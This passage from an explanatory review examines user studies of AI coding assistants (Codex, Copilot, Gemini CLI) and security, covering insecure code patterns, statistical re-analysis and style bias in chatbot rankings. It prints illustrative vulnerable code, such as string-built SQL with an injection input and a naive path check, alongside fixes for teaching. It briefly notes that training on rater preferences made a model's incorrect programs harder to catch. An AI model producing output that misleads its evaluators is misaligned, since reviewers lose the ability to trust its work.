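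Some C solutions handled negative numbers by multiplying them by −1, a mistake that only assistant users made. A typical C integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so this fails for the lowest number because its positive counterpart doesn't fit. A test with −5 or −7,000,000 would not have exposed the mistake.

### A database command built by joining strings

The insecure database solutions had the same flaw as the online shop's search page. A function of this kind might contain the following line:

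```javascript
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");
```

It joins fixed pieces of text to whatever the user typed. For the name Lee and the age 20, the database receives this command and adds one student:

```sql
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Lee', 20)
```

Now suppose that someone gives the age as 21 and types `Lee', 20), ('Mallory` as the name. The quotation mark after "Lee" ends the name early, and the database receives:

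```sql
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Lee', 20), ('Mallory', 21)
```

It adds two students instead of one.

A prepared statement avoids this by keeping the command separate from the values:

```javascript
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

The question marks reserve places for two values. The database works out the command's structure first, then treats whatever the user typed only as data. The same attack would add one student named "Lee', 20), ('Mallory".

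Both versions work for Lee, so a participant who tried only that name would see no difference. The name O'Brien would make the first version fail with an error message, because its apostrophe also ends the name early. A programmer testing with ordinary names would therefore discover the flaw only if one of them had an apostrophe.

Codex sometimes used prepared statements but more often built queries by joining strings, which is insecure. One participant asked it for a function that would add the inputs to the table, got one that joined strings, and copied it.

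### A folder check that looks only at how the path begins

For the file-access task, Codex often wrote a check like this one:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function refuses any path that doesn't begin with `/safedir` and opens everything else. But the beginning of a path doesn't determine where it ends up:

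| Path | Where it leads | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | A file in the folder | Opens it, correctly |
| `/etc/passwd` | A system file | Refuses, correctly |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | The same system file | Opens it |
| `/safedir/b/a.txt`, where `b` is a link | A file in another folder | Opens it |
| `/safedir-old/a.txt` | A file in a different folder | Opens it |

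In the third path, the two dots mean "go up one folder", which takes the computer out of `/safedir` before it looks for the file. In the fourth, `b` is a symbolic link, an entry that looks like a folder but sends the computer somewhere else. The researchers tested solutions on a path like this. The last path isn't mentioned in their grading rules. It gets through because the function compares characters instead of folder names.

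The repair is to work out the real location first:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not real.startswith("/safedir/"):
        return None
    return open(real)
```

`realpath` follows the dots and links and returns the final location, and the extra slash rules out `/safedir-old`. This version gives the right result for all five paths. (An attacker who could replace a folder with a link between the check and the opening of the file might still get around it.)

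One participant asked Codex for a function that opened a file, then added that it should not open files outside `/safedir`. Codex returned code that checked how the path began. This seemed to provide the security the participant had asked for, and the participant submitted it. Participants with secure solutions had usually already known about resolving paths or had learned about it on the web.

### How secure participants thought their code was

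After the tasks, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I think I solved this task securely", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, assistant users rated their solutions as more secure than the control group did on every task.

These averages include people whose solutions really were secure, so the ratings that people gave their insecure solutions are a better sign of overconfidence. The first version of the paper has the fullest figures, although the researchers later revised some grades:

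| Task | Own insecure solution rated secure: assistant users | Own insecure solution rated secure: controls | Trust in assistant: insecure solutions | Trust in assistant: secure solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Signing | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| File access | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Database | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Number formatting | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

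Among participants whose solutions were insecure, those who used the assistant rated their code as more secure than the control group did on all five tasks. The assistant users were only mildly overconfident, since their ratings were near 3, which means "neither agree nor disagree". On the database task, they leaned slightly towards thinking their code was not secure.

The last two columns show how strongly assistant users agreed that they had trusted the assistant to produce secure code. On every task, those with insecure solutions had trusted it more. Based on the final grades, average agreement for the file access task was 4.0 among people with insecure solutions and 1.5 among those with secure ones.

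Trusting the assistant may have led people to accept flaws in its code. But people who understood security would have been more likely both to write secure code and to distrust the assistant, which would produce the same pattern even if trust had no effect. Participants also rated their trust after the work, so someone who had struggled with the assistant and then solved the task alone would naturally report having trusted it less.

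Several of these averages come from very few people. In the final grades, only four assistant users had a secure file-access solution, and only one had a secure signing solution. That person strongly agreed that the signing solution was secure and strongly disagreed that they had trusted the assistant. In the final paper, Perry and colleagues highlight ratings of 3.5 and 2.0 for insecure encryption solutions, but only two people in the control group had one. They report no significance tests for any of the ratings. The consistent direction across tasks is some evidence of overconfidence, but we can't say much about its size.

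This is a different kind of overconfidence from the one in the Purdue study, where readers judged text that somebody else had written and had no stake in it. The Stanford participants judged code they had submitted themselves, often after working on it for ten minutes or more, and people may be more generous to their own work. The Stanford experiment also had a control group, which the Purdue study did not.

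In the Stanford experiment, Codex mostly returned code without a chatbot's friendly explanations, so the experiment did not test the effect of polished prose, and tone is very unlikely to have caused the extra confidence. The participants' comments suggest other reasons. One said, "Yes I trust [the AI], it used library functions." Another, who felt very weak at JavaScript, trusted the machine to know more. Either reason could apply just as well to a chatbot that explained its code badly.

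### Copying and editing

The researchers also recorded what participants did with Codex's output. They calculated the share of its outputs that people copied into their solutions:

| Task | Copied by people without security experience | Copied by people with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| File access | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Number formatting | 0% | 0% |

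Security experience made a clear difference only on the encryption and database tasks. A little training may help most on these tasks, since introductory courses routinely cover the dangers of homemade ciphers and SQL injection. The percentages are low partly because participants made an average of 4.6 requests per task and would seldom copy every result.

Copying is an imperfect measure of reliance, because people can retype code or borrow its idea. The researchers therefore measured the edit distance between each submitted solution and the most similar output from Codex, adjusted for length. Edit distance is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. They found that 87% of secure solutions differed substantially from anything Codex had written. Insecure and partially secure solutions varied widely, from near copies to completely different code.

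Perry and colleagues take this to mean that secure solutions required substantial editing. Some probably did, but a solution written from scratch would also differ greatly from Codex's output. The 87% therefore shows that few secure solutions were close copies of that output, not that people turned insecure suggestions into secure code.

Only about 1% of participants' requests to Codex mentioned security or safety, and these apparently came from two people. One of them first asked how to print in C and then added "make this more secure".

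People who changed the assistant's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied when raised, had fewer insecure solutions on four tasks. On the encryption task, 20% of them had an insecure solution, compared with 70% of those who left the setting alone. The higher setting may have helped, but the people who experimented with it may also have been more thorough. About half of the assistant users never changed the setting.

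Two researchers watched the screen recordings to trace the source of each mistake. Codex was involved in most of them. For example, 73% of assistant users mishandled links with Codex involved, and 15% did so without it. The 73% includes mistakes to which the web or the participant also contributed. To tell whether people would have avoided the same mistakes without Codex, we need the control group.

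### Was the code "significantly" less secure?

The final paper's abstract says that assistant users "wrote significantly less secure code". To test this, the researchers used logistic regression, a method that estimates how one factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding others fixed. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) In simplified form, their model was:

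log odds of a secure solution = a + b × assistant + effects of a security class, student status and years of programming

The odds ratio for the assistant is exp(b). For all five tasks combined, b was −0.63, so the odds ratio was about 0.53. A person with a 50% chance of writing a secure solution without the assistant would have about a 35% chance with it.

This estimate has a p-value of 0.056. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 5.6% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% limit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.28 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with a very large effect and, barely, with none. The interval should probably be wider, because the model doesn't seem to account for each person contributing up to five solutions.

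The researchers also ran a separate regression for each task. Anyone who runs five tests has more chances of a false alarm, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold:

threshold for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k / 5

| Task | Odds ratio | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
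| Signing | 0.13 | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Number formatting | 2.64 | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| Database | 0.41 | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| File access | 0.58 | 0.562 | 0.05 |

No task shows a statistically significant difference after correction. The encryption result would be significant by itself, but it misses its corrected threshold of 0.01. On four tasks the odds ratio is below 1, which counts against the assistant.

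The word "significantly" comes from other tests in the paper, each comparing the groups on a single outcome. The p-values are 0.017 for insecure encryption, 0.039 for secure signing, 0.019 for mishandled links and 0.041 for SQL injection. The researchers don't report correcting them for the number of comparisons, and the outcome tested differs from task to task.

Two of the four results are also doubtful. The p-value of 0.041 for SQL injection matches the old figure of one vulnerable solution in the control group. The final table lists three, and with that figure the same test gives about 0.32. The signing result compares one secure solution with three, and the test the researchers used is unreliable for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for them, gives about 0.07.

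Regrading changed the regressions too. In the first version, the p-values were 0.046 for encryption and 0.070 for the database, and the estimate for C was slightly against the assistant instead of in its favor. Because a few changed grades can shift the results this much, none of the individual task results is very reliable. In the abstract of a workshop paper, Perry and colleagues say only that assistant users wrote "less secure code", which is a better summary.

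Still, missing a significance threshold doesn't show that the assistant was harmless, because with 14 controls the experiment had little power to detect effects on single tasks. If half of the controls wrote secure solutions, the true share among assistant users would have to be about 45 percentage points lower for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The estimated effect on the encryption task is also very large, and the recordings show how Codex's code led to particular flaws.

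The agreement across four of the five tasks adds only limited evidence against the assistant. If the assistant had no effect and each task were an independent coin toss, at least four of the five would go against it about 19% of the time. The results also aren't independent, because the same people did all five tasks.

The result is stronger when only solutions that are both correct and secure are counted, which is what an employer would want. The main analysis counts a solution as secure even if it doesn't work. According to the table of grades, 18 of the assistant users' 165 solutions (11%) were fully correct and fully secure, compared with 19 of the controls' 70 (27%), and the controls did better on all five tasks. The paper doesn't report this comparison, and choosing a measure after seeing the results makes a large difference easier to find. The controls were also somewhat more experienced,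 with a median of six years of programming compared with four, though about the same share of each group had taken a security class.

I think the assistant probably made these participants' code less secure, although the experiment can't establish by how much. "Significantly" is a stronger word than the main regression supports, and a larger control group could have shown an effect much smaller than the estimated halving of the odds.

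### Students, short tasks and an old model

Most participants were students, who may know less about security than working developers and had less reason to test their code carefully. But neither long experience nor a security class guaranteed a secure solution. A participant with 44 years of programming experience got signing code from Codex, added a missing line, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the code with the randomness flaw still in it. Another, with 48 years of experience and a security class, submitted encryption code without the tag that lets a recipient detect tampering, because Codex's code hadn't returned it.

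Participants wrote short functions, with no colleagues, code review or automatic scanner to catch a flaw before release. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* criticizes this and similar studies for relying on "toy problems and small task sets". In real projects, review might narrow the gap between the groups, or the gap might widen if programmers accept more code than they can read.

Megha Srivastava, one of the paper's two lead authors, considered code assistants reliable for low-risk work such as exploratory research code, according to SoS-VO's *Code-Generating AI Can Introduce Security Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*. She did not regard the results as a complete condemnation of the tools.

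The model's age is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the results now. Codex produced trivial ciphers and struggled to stay in C, and a 2022 experiment can't predict how a newer model's output could be better or worse. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, still uses the Stanford result as the premise for a study of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The reasoning is that if nobody asks for security, the program ships with whatever the model does by default. This doesn't depend on Codex, though the size of the problem varies with the model's defaults.

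## Later experiments on security and self-assessment

In three other controlled experiments, programmers with an AI assistant did not write significantly less secure code than programmers without one. In the most recent experiment, professional developers were also just as likely to think their code was secure whether or not they had used the assistant. Overconfidence about security therefore seems common with or without AI, and the evidence that assistants increase it is weaker than the Stanford results suggest.

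### A shopping list in C

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues at New York University asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. The researchers posted their results about three months before the Stanford team did. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions, such as one for adding an item and one for saving the list to a file. They could search the web but not ask other people for help.

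The researchers randomly gave about half of the students an assistant built on code-cushman-001, a fast version of Codex. When a student stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested the next few lines in grey text, and the student could accept them or keep typing. It worked like GitHub Copilot and didn't explain anything.

C leaves the programmer to manage the computer's memory, so small mistakes can be dangerous. One student submitted a suggested function that wrote an item's description into a fixed-size block of memory. The function passed the basic tests, but it never checked the description's length, so a very long item name would overwrite whatever came next in memory.

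Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and counted the flaws per line of code. They then used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment's side effects are not much worse than the old one's. It asks whether the data are strong enough to conclude that:

flaw rate with assistant < 1.10 × flaw rate without

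For the most severe kinds of flaw, the answer was yes among functions that compiled (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06), a finding the abstract doesn't mention. The 10% is a limit the researchers chose for the test, not an increase they observed, so *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* is wrong to report the result as 10% more security bugs.

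Assistant users had fewer severe flaws per line than the control group but slightly more per compiling function (2.21 compared with 2.09). Their programs were longer, averaging 281 lines compared with 248, and extra lines lower the per-line rate even if they don't make the code more secure. Assistant users also finished more functions, so their compiling code contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290 for the control group. A company that released everything its programmers finished would get both more features and more flaws from the assisted group.

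Sandoval and colleagues also found that the students using the assistant wrote 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the assistant's code was about as flawed as their own. Five programs that the model wrote without human help had a similar rate, 2.02 severe flaws per compiling function.

The assistant did help some mistakes spread. The researchers traced one memory error through the recordings of 24 students. In 17 cases the error first appeared in a suggestion, and when a student made it first, the assistant often then suggested it elsewhere in the program. One student received 69 suggestions with this error, accepted five, and had four in the final file.

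The study reports no measure of how secure the students thought their code was.

### One problem with Copilot and one without

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) tested 25 people: 19 graduate students, four undergraduates and two professionals. Each participant solved two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. One problem was to write a sign-in function for an application, and the other was to carry out a list of transactions from a file. The researchers told participants to write secure code.

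Everyone worked under both conditions, so a strong programmer would raise the results of both. But the transactions problem turned out to be much harder, so the researchers had to compare the conditions separately for each problem. This meant each comparison was again between different people, with about ten in each group.

Two people checked every working solution for 11 or 12 kinds of weakness, depending on the problem, and converted the result into a score out of 100. Converted back, the average scores give these numbers of weaknesses:

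| Problem | With Copilot | Without Copilot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (easier) | 2.5 of 11 | 2.1 of 11 | 0.44 |
| Transactions (harder) | 5.2 of 12 | 6.0 of 12 | 0.36 |

Asare and colleagues report in their abstract that access to Copilot "accompanies a more secure solution" on harder problems. They acknowledge in the paper that the difference, less than one weakness per solution among 18 people, is not significant. They suggest that people who struggle with a hard problem may stop thinking about security and settle for anything that works, while Copilot's suggestions stay the same. That is plausible, but the data are too limited to establish an effect that needs explaining.

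The researchers also asked participants how secure they thought their solutions were. The easier problem showed no clear pattern. On the harder one, participants without Copilot were generally less confident, and their solutions were also slightly less secure. The Copilot users' greater confidence may therefore have been justified, so it is not good evidence of overconfidence.

### Why the conclusions differ from Stanford's

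These results conflict with the Stanford study's less than a reader of the abstracts would think. Stanford's overall estimate was also not statistically significant, and all three experiments were so small that they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. Both of the other experiments used only C, the only language in which Stanford participants with the assistant submitted secure solutions more often than the controls. On Stanford's encryption task, where the assistant did the clearest harm, the controls could look up a proper library. Students writing the shopping-list program in C had no such ready-made safe option, and they made the same memory errors as the model.

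The effect of an assistant depends on what its users would have done without it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) cites an earlier lab study of 54 Android developers, in which those who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. An assistant will therefore look worse when its users are compared with people who read the documentation than with people who copy from a forum.

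The three teams also measured security differently. In the Stanford study, a single serious mistake could make a short solution count as insecure. Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws, so one more flaw in a 280-line program barely changes the rate. They also tested whether the assistant's harm was below a limit, whereas the Stanford team tested for any difference. Asare and colleagues left out programs that didn't work, but a broken program could count as secure in Stanford's main analysis.

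Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, blame inconsistent methods like these for much of the disagreement in the field. They recommend giving people and models the same instructions and checking that code works before grading its security. Better methods would help, but I doubt they would produce one answer for all assistants and tasks.

### Professional developers and two security tasks

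For the follow-up study *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through Freelancer, a website for contract work. Each completed one Java task with Copilot and another without. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and included a chat window, so it was much closer to a chatbot than the assistant in the Stanford study.

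Both tasks required a security API, a set of ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption. In the connection task, developers had to set up an encrypted connection to a server. In the Gmail task, they had to let a desktop program count a user's unread messages without giving it the user's password. The Gmail task uses OAuth, a system in which Google asks the user for consent and then gives the program a token that allows limited access to the account.

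The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, so 22 people did each task under each condition. All participants could use the web and knew that the researchers would judge both correctness and security. The researchers checked screen recordings for cheating and excluded five people for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the task they had to do without it.

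The numbers of people in the last two rows follow from the published percentages and descriptions:

| | Connection, with Copilot | Connection, without | Gmail, with Copilot | Gmail, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Average time | 14 min | 26 min | 23 min | 62 min |
| Fully secure programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed their solution was secure | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
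| Disagreed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Copilot had a large effect on whether the Gmail program worked, and the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.007) after the researchers controlled for experience and other background factors. Copilot had no significant effect on security.

A server proves its identity with a certificate, and a program has to check both that the certificate is genuine and that it belongs to the right server. In the connection task, all 44 developers left out the second check. On a café's Wi-Fi, for example, an attacker who controls the network can answer in the server's place with a genuine certificate for a different website. A program that makes only the first check will accept it and send the attacker everything meant for the server. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the flaw, because the program works correctly when nobody is attacking.

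The Gmail programs also shared several faults. For instance, none included the random value that OAuth uses to confirm that a reply belongs to the user's own request.

A few faults varied between people, and only slightly fewer developers with Copilot made each one. In the connection task, 19 developers without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version. Two without Copilot and one with it accepted any certificate. In the Gmail task, two people without Copilot sent data over an unencrypted connection, and nobody with Copilot did.

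No program was fully secure, so that measure can't show whether one group did better than the other. Mousavi and colleagues could have found a difference only in the few faults that some people avoided, and the most common of those affected more than 80% of programs in both conditions. The standard was also strict. For example, it counted leaving the protocol version unspecified as a fault, though this is harmful only if the default version is insecure. An easier task, or a count of faults weighted by severity, might have shown that Copilot made programs more secure or less secure.

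Copilot may still have increased the amount of insecure software. It doubled the number of working Gmail programs from 10 to 20, and all of them were insecure. Developers usually can't release a program that doesn't run, so an assistant can increase the amount of vulnerable code in use without making any individual program less secure.

### Asking the assistant about security

The 44 developers knew that the researchers would judge security, but only seven mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Five of those seven had copied a sentence from the task description, and the other two raised it deliberately.

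One developer got a working Gmail program and then asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot recommended safer storage for passwords and similar data, but the developer submitted the program without making the change.

The other developer began by telling Copilot that it was a security expert. Copilot's first reply had all three faults that the researchers found in the connection task, including code that accepted any certificate. It did warn that this code needed replacing before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, it fixed the certificate fault.

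Mousavi and colleagues then tried a similar request themselves, reopening the chat sessions of 38 participants and asking Copilot to "review the code and improve it based on security best practices". It corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing check of the server's identity in 42%. But in the Gmail programs it didn't mention the missing random value or two other serious omissions.

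A follow-up request therefore takes little effort and can remove some faults, but a developer who treats the reply as a complete review will miss others. The reply may also reassure developers too much. The researchers made these requests after the experiment, so they did not measure how the replies would have changed the developers' confidence.

In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), people with more security expertise were more likely to ask ChatGPT whether their code was secure. If that holds generally, people with less expertise, who most need to be reminded about security, are less likely to ask.

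### Do assistants cause overconfidence?

The strongest evidence that AI assistants make programmers overconfident about the security of their code is the Stanford comparison, in which assistant users rated their insecure solutions as more secure than the control group rated theirs. Mousavi and colleagues asked participants to rate a statement almost identical to the Stanford one, "I believe that I solved this task securely", and found that Copilot had no significant effect on their answers.

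Across both tasks combined, 31 of 44 developers (70%) agreed with the statement after working with Copilot, and 31 of 44 agreed after working without it. None of their programs was fully secure, so by that standard most developers were overconfident. Copilot can't have been the reason, since just as many were overconfident without it.

This result does not rule out an effect of Copilot. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 19 percentage points lower with Copilot to 19 points higher. Three people said their solution was insecure after using Copilot, compared with eight without it, but chance could easily explain a gap of that size. Copilot may have removed a few people's doubts without changing the majority view.

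The two experiments differ most in the confidence of the people without an assistant. On the five-point scale, those in the Stanford study rated their insecure solutions between 2.0 and 3.3 on average, depending on the task. By my calculation from the published percentages, those in the Mousavi study averaged about 4.0 on the connection task and 3.5 on the Gmail task. Professionals may trust their own code more than students do, and freelancers may not want to tell a paying client that their work is insecure.

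Another possible explanation is that developers judge security partly by whether the program runs. On the Gmail task, Copilot users were twice as likely to have a working program, and more of them thought their program was secure (17 compared with 14). On the connection task, every program worked, and slightly fewer Copilot users thought theirs was secure (14 compared with 17). Asare and colleagues likewise found higher confidence with Copilot only on their harder problem. These differences are all small. The explanation also doesn't fit the Stanford study, where assistant users were more confident even though their programs worked less often on four of the five tasks. If this explanation is right, an assistant would raise confidence mainly when it helps people get a program working, even if the code is insecure.

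The claim that assistants make programmers overconfident about security should therefore be limited to the Stanford setting for now. There is better evidence that programmers often overestimate the security of their code and that having an assistant doesn't correct this.

Wrong AI advice can raise confidence in other settings. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) offered people AI answers to obscure film questions, chosen so that the AI would usually be wrong. People's average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

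### Developers working with an agent

The experiments so far have tested assistants that suggest code for a person to accept. Agents edit the files themselves, which may give developers less reason to read each line.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers chose from three tasks: adding a feature to a web application, setting up a new project, or fixing a bug in a file-upload function. None of the task descriptions mentioned security, but each task had a security problem to notice or avoid.

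Only two of the 14 developers caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One was adding a feature that lets users edit their profiles. The agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile by sending a different user number. The developer noticed this by reading the code. The other finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and the agent mentioned a type of attack the developer hadn't considered.

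The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Yet they had just spent part of an interview discussing security, which should have made them more alert than usual. Most had rated their trust in AI-generated code between 4 and 7 out of 10, but their reservations evidently didn't lead them to check it carefully enough.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI leads developers to consider security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. Their observations are consistent with this, but the study had no comparison group. Without the agent, the same developers might have written flawed code themselves and missed the flaws just as often. One developer said he was satisfied with the agent's output for the study but wouldn't have been in his real job. Bappy and colleagues also report a main result inconsistently. They write in several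 places that no developer mentioned security in the first request to the agent, but in another that 12 of the 14 didn't.

Security reminders may help programmers avoid insecure code from chatbots. In an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, described by Bappy and colleagues, developers worked with altered ChatGPT responses that contained insecure code. Many trusted the code, including outdated methods for protecting passwords, but fewer used it when they received security prompts and guidelines.

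### How often models write vulnerable code

Most published vulnerability rates come from testing a model's code without a human user, and they vary widely. Sandoval and colleagues cite two early tests of Copilot. About 40% of its suggestions had security flaws in the first test, which used situations where a flaw was likely, and about 2% did in the second, which used general programming exercises.

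Mousavi and colleagues cite a study of GitHub code that people had written with Copilot and two similar tools, in which about 30% of the snippets had a security weakness. In their own earlier test of ChatGPT on 48 Java security tasks, 70% of the programs misused a security API.

*VibeGuard* (2026) repeats figures from two companies that sell code-checking tools and benefit when customers worry about AI-written code. Veracode reported security flaws in 45% of the code that models wrote for 80 test tasks. CodeRabbit reported in December 2025 that AI-generated code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code, but those issues include much more than security flaws.

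Hamer and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow using CodeQL, a scanner that missed every vulnerability in Asare and colleagues' sample programs even though it was working properly. Sandoval and colleagues rejected scanners for missing real flaws and reporting false ones. A percentage from a scanner can therefore be too low or too high, and is most useful for comparing models on the same tasks.

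I wouldn't apply any of these percentages to the models that programmers use in late 2026. Newer benchmarks, such as *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) and *SecProbe* (2026), test whole coding agents instead of single suggestions. They are particularly relevant to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and mostly skip reading the code. The agent's error rate is then close to that of the finished program, because nobody edits its work. When developers do read and change the code, only experiments with people can show which errors remain.

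### The user studies side by side

All of these studies except the one by Bappy and colleagues compared work with and without an assistant:

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Task | Security result | Confidence result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex (code-davinci-002) | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Fewer secure solutions with assistant on four of five tasks; overall p = 0.056 | Higher with assistant on all five tasks; not tested for significance |
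| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, mostly students | Codex (code-cushman-001) | Shopping list in C | Severe flaws per line at most 10% higher with assistant (p = 0.04 for compiling code, 0.06 for code that passed tests) | Not reported |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students | GitHub Copilot | Two problems in C | No significant difference | Higher with Copilot on the harder problem, where code was also slightly more secure |
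| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | GitHub Copilot (GPT-4o) | Two security tasks in Java | No fully secure programs; no significant difference | 70% thought their solution secure in both conditions |
| Bappy and colleagues | 14 professionals | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Choice of feature, new project or bug fix | Two of 14 caught an unmentioned security problem | Trust in AI code mostly 4 to 7 out of 10; no rating of own solution reported |

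## Whether style sways raters and what training on their choices does

No published experiment seems to have varied only the length or tone of a programming answer and measured how many more errors readers missed. In other subjects, raters (people who compare or score model answers) have favored fluent answers over accurate ones, and they tend to vote for longer ones. Programmers, though, often want less explanation. Developers also use raters' choices to train chatbots. In the main experiment on this kind of training, it made a model's incorrect programs harder to catch, but the programs came without any prose.

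### Experiments that vary style

The closest experiment in programming, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), measured how much software engineers trusted an AI system that reviewed code and explained its comments in one of three forms. The published statistics imply 34 participants. They trusted the system most when full explanations linked its reasons to specific code changes. After allowing for differences between people, the form of explanation accounted for about 20% of the remaining variation in trust, a fairly large effect. But the forms probably also differed in how much information they gave, and a fuller explanation may deserve more trust. The trust scores also can't show whether the engineers accepted more incorrect reviews.

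The closest general study, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), did not cover programming. It used a model to write deliberately flawed answers, then had crowd workers, experts and other models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. The grammar result is easier to interpret, because bad grammar usually leaves the facts intact, while a short answer may leave out something useful. Still, these raters could not run an answer to see whether it worked, as programmers often can.

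Some researchers already treat style as a risk when judging code. For the 2024 paper *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, researchers trained models to pick the better of two programs. They removed comments from part of the training data because machine-written comments may let faulty code "sound right". They also found that comments could make the models' choices worse, but this is evidence about models as judges, not people.

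### How to adjust a ranking for style

Public voting sites provide far more data than experiments do. On Chatbot Arena, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking by giving each model a strength:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

A model can gain strength in this ranking by writing better answers or by writing in a style that voters like. To separate the two, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula in August 2024. With length alone, it becomes:

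log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + g × length difference

length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens. A regression on all the votes then estimates the strengths and *g* together.

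Suppose that chatbots A and B meet 200 times, with these invented results:

| Tokens in A and B | Length difference | Wins for A | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 0 | 45 of 100 | −0.20 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.5 | 60 of 100 | 0.41 |

A wins 105 of the 200 votes, so it ranks above B without an adjustment. In the first row the answers are equally long, so the log odds of −0.20 reflect only the difference in strength. In the second row, −0.20 + 0.5*g* must equal 0.41, so *g* is about 1.2. After the adjustment B ranks above A, because A won a majority only when its answers were longer.

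Li and colleagues also adjusted for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone to the method.

A newer analysis found a similar preference for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) is based on votes by users of the company's own chat application. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also preferred richer formatting and, oddly, answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for these features changed some models' ranks considerably:

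| Model | Rank without style adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for length, formatting and loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

We can't tell from either analysis how much style affects rankings for coding. Only 12.4% of Scale AI's prompts were about coding, and Li and colleagues compared rankings for all questions and for hard questions.

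Both analyses are also observational. A longer answer may win because it includes a step the shorter one left out, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model deserved. Nobody checked whether the winning answers were correct, so the adjusted rankings still measure what voters liked.

### What programmers vote for

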